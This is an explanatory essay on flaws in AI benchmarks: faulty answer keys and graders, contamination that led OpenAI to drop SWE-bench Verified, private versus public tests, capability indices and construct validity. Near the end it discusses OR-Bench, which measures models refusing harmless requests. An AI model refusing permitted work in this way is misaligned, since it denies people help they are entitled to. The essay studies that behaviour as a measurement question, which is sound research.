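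Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). By comparison, a random sample of 50 GSM8K questions would contain only four or five invalid ones, based on an earlier manual revision that labelled 88 of 997 as invalid. The new method also led the expert to 16 invalid questions that the revision had missed. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article about the work, gives 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks and says that up to one in twenty benchmarks is invalid, but the paper's 5% figure refers to questions in GSM8K.

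Many of the faults were in the scoring. In one GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question had two decimals. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 check the first 100 questions, about 30 turned out to be invalid, and 93% of those had grading problems. These scores came from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and a different grader might not make the same mistakes. An auditor who reads only the questions and the answer key would miss such faults, because they show up only in the models' outputs.

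The method is hard to apply to new frontier benchmarks. Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, and few new benchmarks have that many. If every model fails a question, its results don't correlate with anything, so a wrong answer key on a very hard problem stays hidden until some models solve it. A sound question can also look suspicious because it tests a different skill from the rest. An expert therefore makes the final judgement, and the statistics are used only to choose which questions to read first.

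A few strong models may be enough to find wrong answer keys if the auditor compares their actual answers. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found wrong keys in 63 of 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the cases that Yue and Vance resolved. The 63 errors were 1.2% of the questions tested. The real share may be higher, because this method misses wrong keys that the models have memorised.

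An audit can itself be wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examine audits that slightly alter a benchmark's questions to check whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. They argue that an audit's conclusions can result from details of how the auditors ran the test, without anyone noticing.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was already the product of an audit. OpenAI published it in August 2024 to remove impossible tasks from the original SWE-bench, and companies soon reported scores on it for most new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

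The first was flawed tests. The benchmark grades a model's bug fix by running automated tests on it. OpenAI found that some of these tests were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the fix, and others were too wide, checking for behaviour that isn't in the task description. Both kinds can reject a fix that does everything in the description.

The second was contamination, the presence of benchmark material in a model's training data. The tasks come from open-source projects, whose bugs and fixes anyone can read online. OpenAI presents evidence of it in models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Akhtar and colleagues' summary is that scores increasingly reflect a model's exposure to the projects in training rather than its general coding ability.

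Flawed tests and contamination do more harm together. Flawed tests lower the scores of models that work only from the description, but a model that has memorized the original fix can meet a hidden requirement that the description doesn't imply. In the formula, contamination raises *m* for some models and not for others. SWE-bench Verified could therefore rank a model that has memorized more fixes above one that is better at programming.

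OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), estimated that about 30% of the tasks in Pro were broken too. AI agents reviewed tasks under human supervision, and people annotated tasks in a separate campaign. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a model that solved all the sound ones would score about 70%, and a higher score would be a reason to suspect contamination.

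Tests can also be too lenient. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor, an outsider, audited a public set of programming tests and found that some wrong solutions passed, even though the benchmark's creators had praised the quality of their test cases. Errors like this raise scores, so an auditor has to report whether errors raise or lower scores, as well as how many there are.

Benchmarks for agents can also fail because of the simulated tools that the model uses. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares the tools in four benchmarks with their descriptions. In AgentDojo, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change stored data behave differently from their descriptions. If a tool reports success without making the change, a grader that relies on the report will give credit for work that didn't happen. The paper recommends that graders check the stored data. Three of the four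 benchmark teams received the findings. The fourth team, MM-ToolSandbox's, doesn't accept outside reports, so the benchmark's users may never hear of the problem.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would contain audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked tasks and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. The second score would be especially useful because readers could compare it with the full-set score to see whether the faulty tasks change models' ranks as well as their scores.

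### Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews

Most audits cover one benchmark, and the auditors choose their own standards. On 8 October 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, announced the launch of Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project meant to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Readers can filter Epoch AI's list of benchmarks by verdict: verified, flawed or not enough information.

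A separate verdict for missing information makes sense, because a benchmark may be excellent even if its owner discloses too little to judge it. But "flawed" is hard to act on without details. The label would cover both a test with 5% wrong answers in its key and one with 42%. Even with its errors, the first version of FrontierMath ranked models much as the corrected version does. Someone deciding whether to trust a score needs to know how many tasks are faulty, whether the errors raise or lower scores, and whether they affect some models more than others.

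Epoch AI is also an interested party, since it develops FrontierMath and other benchmarks and builds its index from many more. It has published embarrassing results about its own work, but outsiders can trust a verdict more easily if they can read the evidence behind it.

### The case for and against private questions

The main argument for keeping a benchmark's tasks private is the risk of contamination. A model can't memorise answers that never appeared in its training data, and developers can't practise on questions they haven't seen. SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen when tasks are public.

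Keeping the questions private protects a benchmark only partly. Testing a proprietary model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so they stay secret only if the developer does not save them for training. Developers can also write their own problems in the same style once they know roughly what the benchmark covers.

The main argument against private benchmarks is that outsiders can't check them. Errors in FrontierMath lowered scores for about a year and a half after its launch, and almost nobody outside Epoch AI could have found them. Outsiders also can't judge whether the questions cover the field the benchmark's name suggests, or whether the grader accepts reasonable answers.

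Publishing the questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. MMLU dates from 2020, and researchers were still finding wrong answer keys in December 2026. SWE-bench Verified was public for a year and a half before OpenAI stopped using it. Checking takes skilled people and money whether the questions are public or private, but anyone who has both can check a public benchmark without permission, and others can verify the result.

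Ownership is a further concern. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders can't rule out that the access helped, and competitors without it can't study the problems to see where their models fail. A company that writes, runs and reports its own private benchmark has an even stronger interest in the result, with no second party involved.

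### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found in their survey that keeping questions private made no clear difference to saturation, so they advise designers not to rely on private questions alone to prevent it. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence is very weak because the survey compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones.

About 48% of the benchmarks in the survey were highly saturated. At that rate, about two of the four private benchmarks would be highly saturated. If privacy halved the rate, about one would be, and four benchmarks are too few to reliably tell these rates apart. Even finding none highly saturated would not have been conclusive, because at a 48% rate that would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

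Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether keeping a benchmark private works. If models keep improving, they will eventually master a private test, and its owner should want the scores to show that. Privacy is meant to ensure that high scores reflect skill rather than memory. A public benchmark whose answers models had memorized could saturate in the same month as a private one whose subject they had learned. Publishing a random half of a question pool, withholding the rest, and comparing scores on the two halves would be a better test of whether privacy helps.

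### Anthropic's internal index

A capability index can be private too. Anthropic's internal index includes many unpublished tests. The company can write harder tests as the public ones saturate, and those tests are unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

Outsiders can't directly compare Anthropic's index with the ECI, even though both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. If Anthropic's tests include more long programming tasks than the ECI's, for example, models that are good at those tasks will score higher on its index. Without the scores on each benchmark, nobody outside Anthropic can refit the index, leave out a doubtful test or measure how much one group of tests affects the result.

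Only a few models have published values on both indices, but they allow a rough check. Between OpenAI's o1 and o3, Anthropic's index rises by 6.5 points and Epoch AI's by 4.4. Noise could easily explain a difference of two points. But if the same ratio held across the scale, progress would look almost 1.5 times as fast on Anthropic's index, and it would be misleading to compare its yearly gain with Epoch AI's trend of 14 points.

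Anthropic can still use the index to tell whether its own progress has sped up, because stretching the scale by a constant factor doesn't change the ratio of the new pace to the old. But changing the mix of benchmarks could distort that ratio. If the company added tests in a field where its models were improving especially fast, the index could show an acceleration that a fixed set of tests would not, and outsiders couldn't detect this.

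Anthropic could make its scale easier to compare with the ECI without publishing any test questions. It could report values for a few dozen models that are also in the ECI, including models from other companies, so that researchers could estimate how to convert between the two scales. It could also publish a second version of its scale, fitted only to public benchmarks, to show how much the internal tests change the results.

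### What benchmark papers disclose

A score can't be checked if nobody records how the test was run, even when the questions are public. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't decide which score to cite. The two tests had used different agent software, and the official version had changed in the meantime.

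They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, which consist of questions or short coding problems. For each paper, a single auditor scored up to five kinds of information as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1), using the paper and its public code. These are the averages:

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
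| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agent software and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. Several named a downloadable package by a label that its owner can later attach to different contents, so someone following the same instructions a year later may run a different test. SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants, scored lowest at 0.20. AgentBench, which covers eight kinds of environment, scored highest among the agent benchmarks at 0.70, partly because it counts each type of failure.

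The extra category for agent software slightly raises the agent papers' average, because their score in that category, 0.44, is above their overall average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average. On the four categories that apply to both groups, the agent papers average 0.36.

The scoring of cost was also uneven. The programming benchmark MBPP got full marks for reporting training compute, while SWE-bench got zero although its paper also reports it. Giving MBPP a zero too would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59, still well above the agent papers' average.

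Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three scores. Even three changes of half a point in the same direction would move the agent average by less than 0.04. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because twelve well-known examples can't represent the whole literature. Disclosure also isn't the same as quality, since a careful experiment may be poorly described and a paper could disclose everything about a badly designed test.

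The audit found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that the test software automatically record every run, including versions, settings, cost and types of failure. This would work for private benchmarks too, because the record doesn't have to contain the questions. Epoch AI already publishes the task definitions for several benchmarks it runs, and plans to link each result to the exact version of the code that produced it.

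### Partial access

Benchmark owners can let outsiders check some things without publishing the whole test. The simplest way is to release sample questions. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and recommends that readers read the full logs of models' attempts at them. From these, readers can see how hard the problems are, what instructions the model gets and how the grader treats its answers.

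Samples are less useful for estimating the error rate. If 12 problems were a random sample and a reader could recognise every error, the chance of seeing no errors would be about 0.1% with an error rate of 42%, but 54% with an error rate of 5%. In practice, owners choose which problems to show and have an incentive to check those more carefully than the rest. Readers, like Epoch AI's reviewers, also find it hard to spot a mistake in a problem that takes hours to solve.

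A benchmark's owner can also withhold some questions from anyone who has access to the rest. If a company has seen 250 questions and its model does much better on them than on 50 similar ones it hasn't seen, the access probably helped. With scores around 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so this comparison would usually miss a 5-point advantage from prior access but detect a 25-point one. The owner also has to publish both scores. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early discussion of that benchmark, mentions talk of a subset that Epoch AI keeps private from OpenAI, but adds that results on it didn't seem to be public.

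Confidential review by a third party goes further. The reviewer can read every question, test the grader, look at the models' outputs and publish the share of faulty tasks without revealing any of them. This is the only arrangement here that could have measured FrontierMath's error rate while keeping the whole benchmark in use. However, readers can't repeat the reviewer's work and have to trust it, so the reviewer's independence matters a great deal. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors. The auditors would not depend on any single funder, and companies would have no seats on the board. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already do some safety evaluations with developers, and the proposal would extend outside auditing to every benchmark score in a model release.

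Owners could also publish a table showing which questions each model got right, without the text of the questions. The Stanford method can flag suspicious questions from this table alone, and researchers could use it to estimate noise or compare two models question by question. An outsider could then tell the owner that question 117, for example, has an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers, but only someone with access to the question could find out why.

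Publishing a benchmark after it is retired lets anyone inspect all of it. Once a benchmark is saturated, secrecy protects little, unless a successor uses the same kind of questions. Tier 4 of FrontierMath reached that point in September 2026. Releasing a retired test would let researchers check old scores and learn which kinds of errors its reviewers missed. Publication comes too late for decisions people made while the benchmark was in use, so it works best together with a confidential review at the start. An owner who promises in advance to publish also has a stronger reason to get the answers right, because everyone will eventually see them.

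## Reviews of benchmark papers: why separating models is not enough

Even if auditors confirm every answer key, they may not know whether a benchmark measures the ability in its name. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is one example.

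### A perfect ranking of the wrong skill

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that comforts anxious patients, and a company offers the hospital a test called ComfortBench. Each of the 2,000 questions describes a patient in a long, tangled paragraph, gives a set of rules for kind replies, and asks which of four replies follows the rules. Twenty models released over three years score between 30% and 90%. The scores have very little noise and rank the models in exactly the same order as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

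The hospital then asks patients to rate real conversations with all 20 models. The ratings are unrelated to the models' order on the index, which is also their order on ComfortBench. ComfortBench separates the models extremely well, but it measures careful reading and logic. The hospital could have got the same ranking from the index, and neither helps it choose a comforting chatbot. More questions or repeated runs wouldn't change this.

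BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has a milder form of the problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares how 53 models rank on different benchmarks. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. A better score may therefore only mean that a model has become better at reasoning, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

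### What 445 benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark creators deal with construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers checked those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

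One reviewer per paper answered questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's claims. A second person sorted the answers into fixed categories, and the first reviewer checked the result. The team reviewed 46 randomly chosen papers twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52, where 0 is what random answers would give and 1 is perfect. For a question with three options, that means the two reviews gave the same answer about 68% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate, especially for questions that call for judgement.

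Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested, because the concept has several definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half the papers (53%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

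Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, the school mathematics test:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear definition, but no separate measures of reading comprehension and logical reasoning |
| Measure only that | Arithmetic slips also cost points; the creators gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the benchmark |
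| Choose representative tasks | Varied questions that people checked, but no reworded versions to test robustness |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, since all the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret questions; models later did much worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
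| Justify the benchmark's validity | Comparison with older mathematics datasets, but no account of how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, and that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

A review like this measures what authors wrote, which may differ from how well their benchmark works. A paper may report no statistical test, yet its benchmark may have thousands of questions and differences between models far too large to be luck. Another paper may define its subject carefully but have a faulty answer key. FrontierMath's expert review would look good in any such survey, though it missed many errors. Nobody could have predicted from the paper that correcting those errors would hardly change the models' order. To learn how much the weaknesses in the 445 papers affect scores, someone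 would have to fix them in a sample of benchmarks and test the same models again.

The review also gives every paper equal weight, including those whose benchmarks nobody uses. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference.

### Which benchmarks developers display

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) presents Benchmarking-Cultures-25, a dataset of the 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers displayed in announcements of 139 models during 2025.

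Most of these benchmarks are of little use for comparing companies. For 146 of them (63%), only one developer displayed a score, and 89 appeared in only one release. AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest, was the most common and appeared in 47% of the announcements analysed. MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, came tenth with about 25%. Two announcements picked at random will both show AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and MMMLU about 6% of the time, and some of those pairs will come from the same company.

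Part of this fragmentation is harmless, because the dataset includes models that generate images, audio or video, for which a programming test would be irrelevant. Developers may also publish other scores in technical documents, which Baack and colleagues left out. That probably explains why none of the 231 benchmarks measures bias or other safety problems, even though developers do report scores on BBQ, a bias test, elsewhere.

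The popular benchmarks cover a narrow range of subjects. The most popular after AIME 2025 are GPQA Diamond, the programming test LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. Baack and colleagues classify 10 of the top 15 as testing mathematics at least in part, although they count only physics, chemistry and biology questions in one of the ten, GPQA Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam, which is meant to cover expert knowledge broadly, is 41% mathematics.

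Developers also disagree about what the same benchmark measures. Only 54% of the announcements that included LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test, while others listed it under reasoning or agent skills. The creators of popular general-knowledge benchmarks distinguish knowledge from reasoning but, according to Baack and colleagues, don't define the difference.

Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism hardly affects a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report, but roughly half would have done so even at a constant rate, because the benchmark was only about six months old in July. Developers kept using the benchmark, but this doesn't establish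 that the criticism had no effect.

### Hardt: trust the ranking more than the score

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), summarises his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites his book for the idea that benchmarks are the field's "iron rule", meaning that researchers justify a new method mainly by beating the best existing score.

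Hardt gives his reasons in an essay about the book, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). In theory, researchers should keep test data locked away, because people who see it repeatedly will tune their models to it. In practice, they put the data online and competed on it for years. The rankings held up, even though this should have made the results worthless. Models that did better on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, also did better on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of the same size, and the main ImageNet-era designs ranked in the same order when trained on it from scratch.

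In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes an experiment in which researchers made a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points even though the datasets were similar, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

Hardt doesn't think this success automatically extends to language models, for three reasons. The first is unequal preparation. Developers train on huge amounts of web text, so one model may have practised a task far more than another. His remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific examples before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this remedy with a variant that doesn't need training data. It reports that models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test,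 but that the two rankings became much more alike after every model had adapted to the task.

Hardt's second reason is that language models take many tests, and no method of combining rankings is perfect. Suppose the overall winner is the model with the best average place across three benchmarks. Model A places 1st, 1st and 2nd, and model B places 2nd, 2nd and 1st, so A wins. Now add two weak models that finish behind both on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third. A drops to 4th on the third benchmark, which makes its average place 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now wins, although neither model has changed.

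The third is that people are running out of ways to grade models that surpass them. Using other models as judges introduces bias. Statistical corrections exist, but Hardt says that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

### Burnham: start with the question

Greg Burnham judges a benchmark by whether it helps answer a big question about AI. His list in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* includes whether AI can do a whole job, learn from experience, do AI research or come up with new ideas.

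EBR-bench, for example, has a model play a long strategic board game repeatedly. The models play fairly well from the start but have shown little or no improvement with practice. Burnham values the benchmark because it would reveal such improvement if it appeared. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved mathematical problems that probably require new ideas, so even one solution would be worth studying. Burnham's favourite test of whether AI can do a job is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

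Hardt and Burnham both think benchmarks have been useful despite serious flaws, and both worry about models that have been prepared for the test. Neither would treat a high score as proof of a broad ability. Burnham concludes only that high scorers on GPQA Diamond are good at questions of that kind, which fits Hardt's finding that scores don't carry over.

Hardt and Burnham would probably choose different benchmarks, though. Hardt's argument favours a test of one task, with many questions and equally prepared models, whose ranking other researchers can reproduce on new data. Andon Café can't provide this because it is a single café. Burnham accepts that such work may look more like repeated case studies than traditional benchmarks. On Open Problems, he cares more about whether any model finds a new idea than about how the models rank.

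The clearest conflict is over Hardt's procedure of training every model on the task before testing it. Burnham wants to know, among other things, how well models handle tasks far from their training, and this procedure would remove the difference he wants to measure. It would also make the result less useful to customers, who use the model as it comes. The procedure is fairer for a researcher comparing training methods, but outsiders may be unable to apply it to proprietary models because it requires further training.

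Koyejo resolves a similar dispute by asking which decision a score has to support. A developer that follows a misleading benchmark mostly wastes its own time. If a regulator approves an unsafe system because of a misleading benchmark, other people suffer the consequences. Rankings may be enough for the developer, but the regulator needs to know what a score means in actual use.

### The case for disagreeing with the index

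The benchmarks that correlate most strongly with a capability index add the least information to it. If a benchmark correlates with the index at 0.95, the index already accounts for 90% of the variation in its scores (0.95²), and much of the rest is probably noise. If another benchmark correlates at 0.4, the index accounts for only 16%. If the other 84% reflects a real skill, someone who already knows the index values will learn far more from this benchmark than from the first.

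For example, suppose the hospital drops ComfortBench and has nurses grade each model's replies in 200 realistic conversations, and the grades correlate with the index at only 0.4. Ranking benchmarks by agreement with the index would put this test near the bottom, even though it may be the only one that helps the hospital. Developers are also likely to have neglected skills that the index leaves out, so a benchmark for those skills could expose weaknesses that dozens of mathematics and coding tests would miss.

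But a useless test would also correlate poorly with the index. To tell the two apart, the hospital can split the conversations into random halves and check whether the models rank similarly on both. If scores on the halves correlate at *h*, the reliability of the full test, meaning the share of variation that would recur with new conversations of the same kind, is 2*h*/(1 + *h*). Subtracting the share that the index explains leaves the part due to something else that is repeatable. Here are two tests that both correlate with the index at 0.4, assuming that the index itself has little error:

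| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between halves | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Reliability of the full test | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Variation the index explains | 16% | 16% |
| Other repeatable variation | 74% | 4% |
| Noise | 10% | 80% |

Test X measures something the index misses, while Test Y is mostly noise. The models should span a wide range of capability to avoid range restriction.

High reliability doesn't show that Test X measures comfort. The nurses may consistently prefer long replies, for example. Scoring methods can have large effects of this kind. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that sharing a format (multiple choice, exact matching of free answers, or grading by a language model) predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject.

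The hospital therefore needs a second measure of the same skill that works differently, such as the patients' ratings. If the two measures still correlate after the hospital subtracts what the index predicts from each, they probably have something in common besides general capability. With 20 models, this partial correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level.

OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, passes a similar check. Its average correlation with other tests of excessive refusal was 0.52 to 0.62 higher than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. A merely noisy benchmark would also correlate weakly with tests of general capability, but it wouldn't correlate well with other tests of excessive refusal.

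Results for individual questions offer another way to check whether two benchmarks measure different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* fitted pairs of benchmarks with either one ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted answers left out of the fit. Fitting noise doesn't help predict new answers, so a clear gain from separate abilities suggests a real difference. Prediction was scored as the chance that the fit rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised this score by an average of 0.062 for pairs of refusal and excessive-refusal benchmarks, but by only 0.011 for pairs of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Distinguishing knowledge from reasoning thus makes little difference to how models rank.

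The larger gain doesn't prove that refusal and excessive refusal are two separate traits. Both kinds of benchmark may measure caution but score it in opposite directions. A single shared ability can't represent that inverse relationship, and this limitation may account for much of the gain.

None of these checks works when no model has the skill yet. If practice doesn't help any model on EBR-bench, the differences in how much they improve are all noise, and the results look the same as those from a benchmark that can't detect learning. Testing people would help distinguish the two cases. If people improve over repeated games and the models don't, the game rewards practice, and the models' flat results are evidence that they aren't learning from it.
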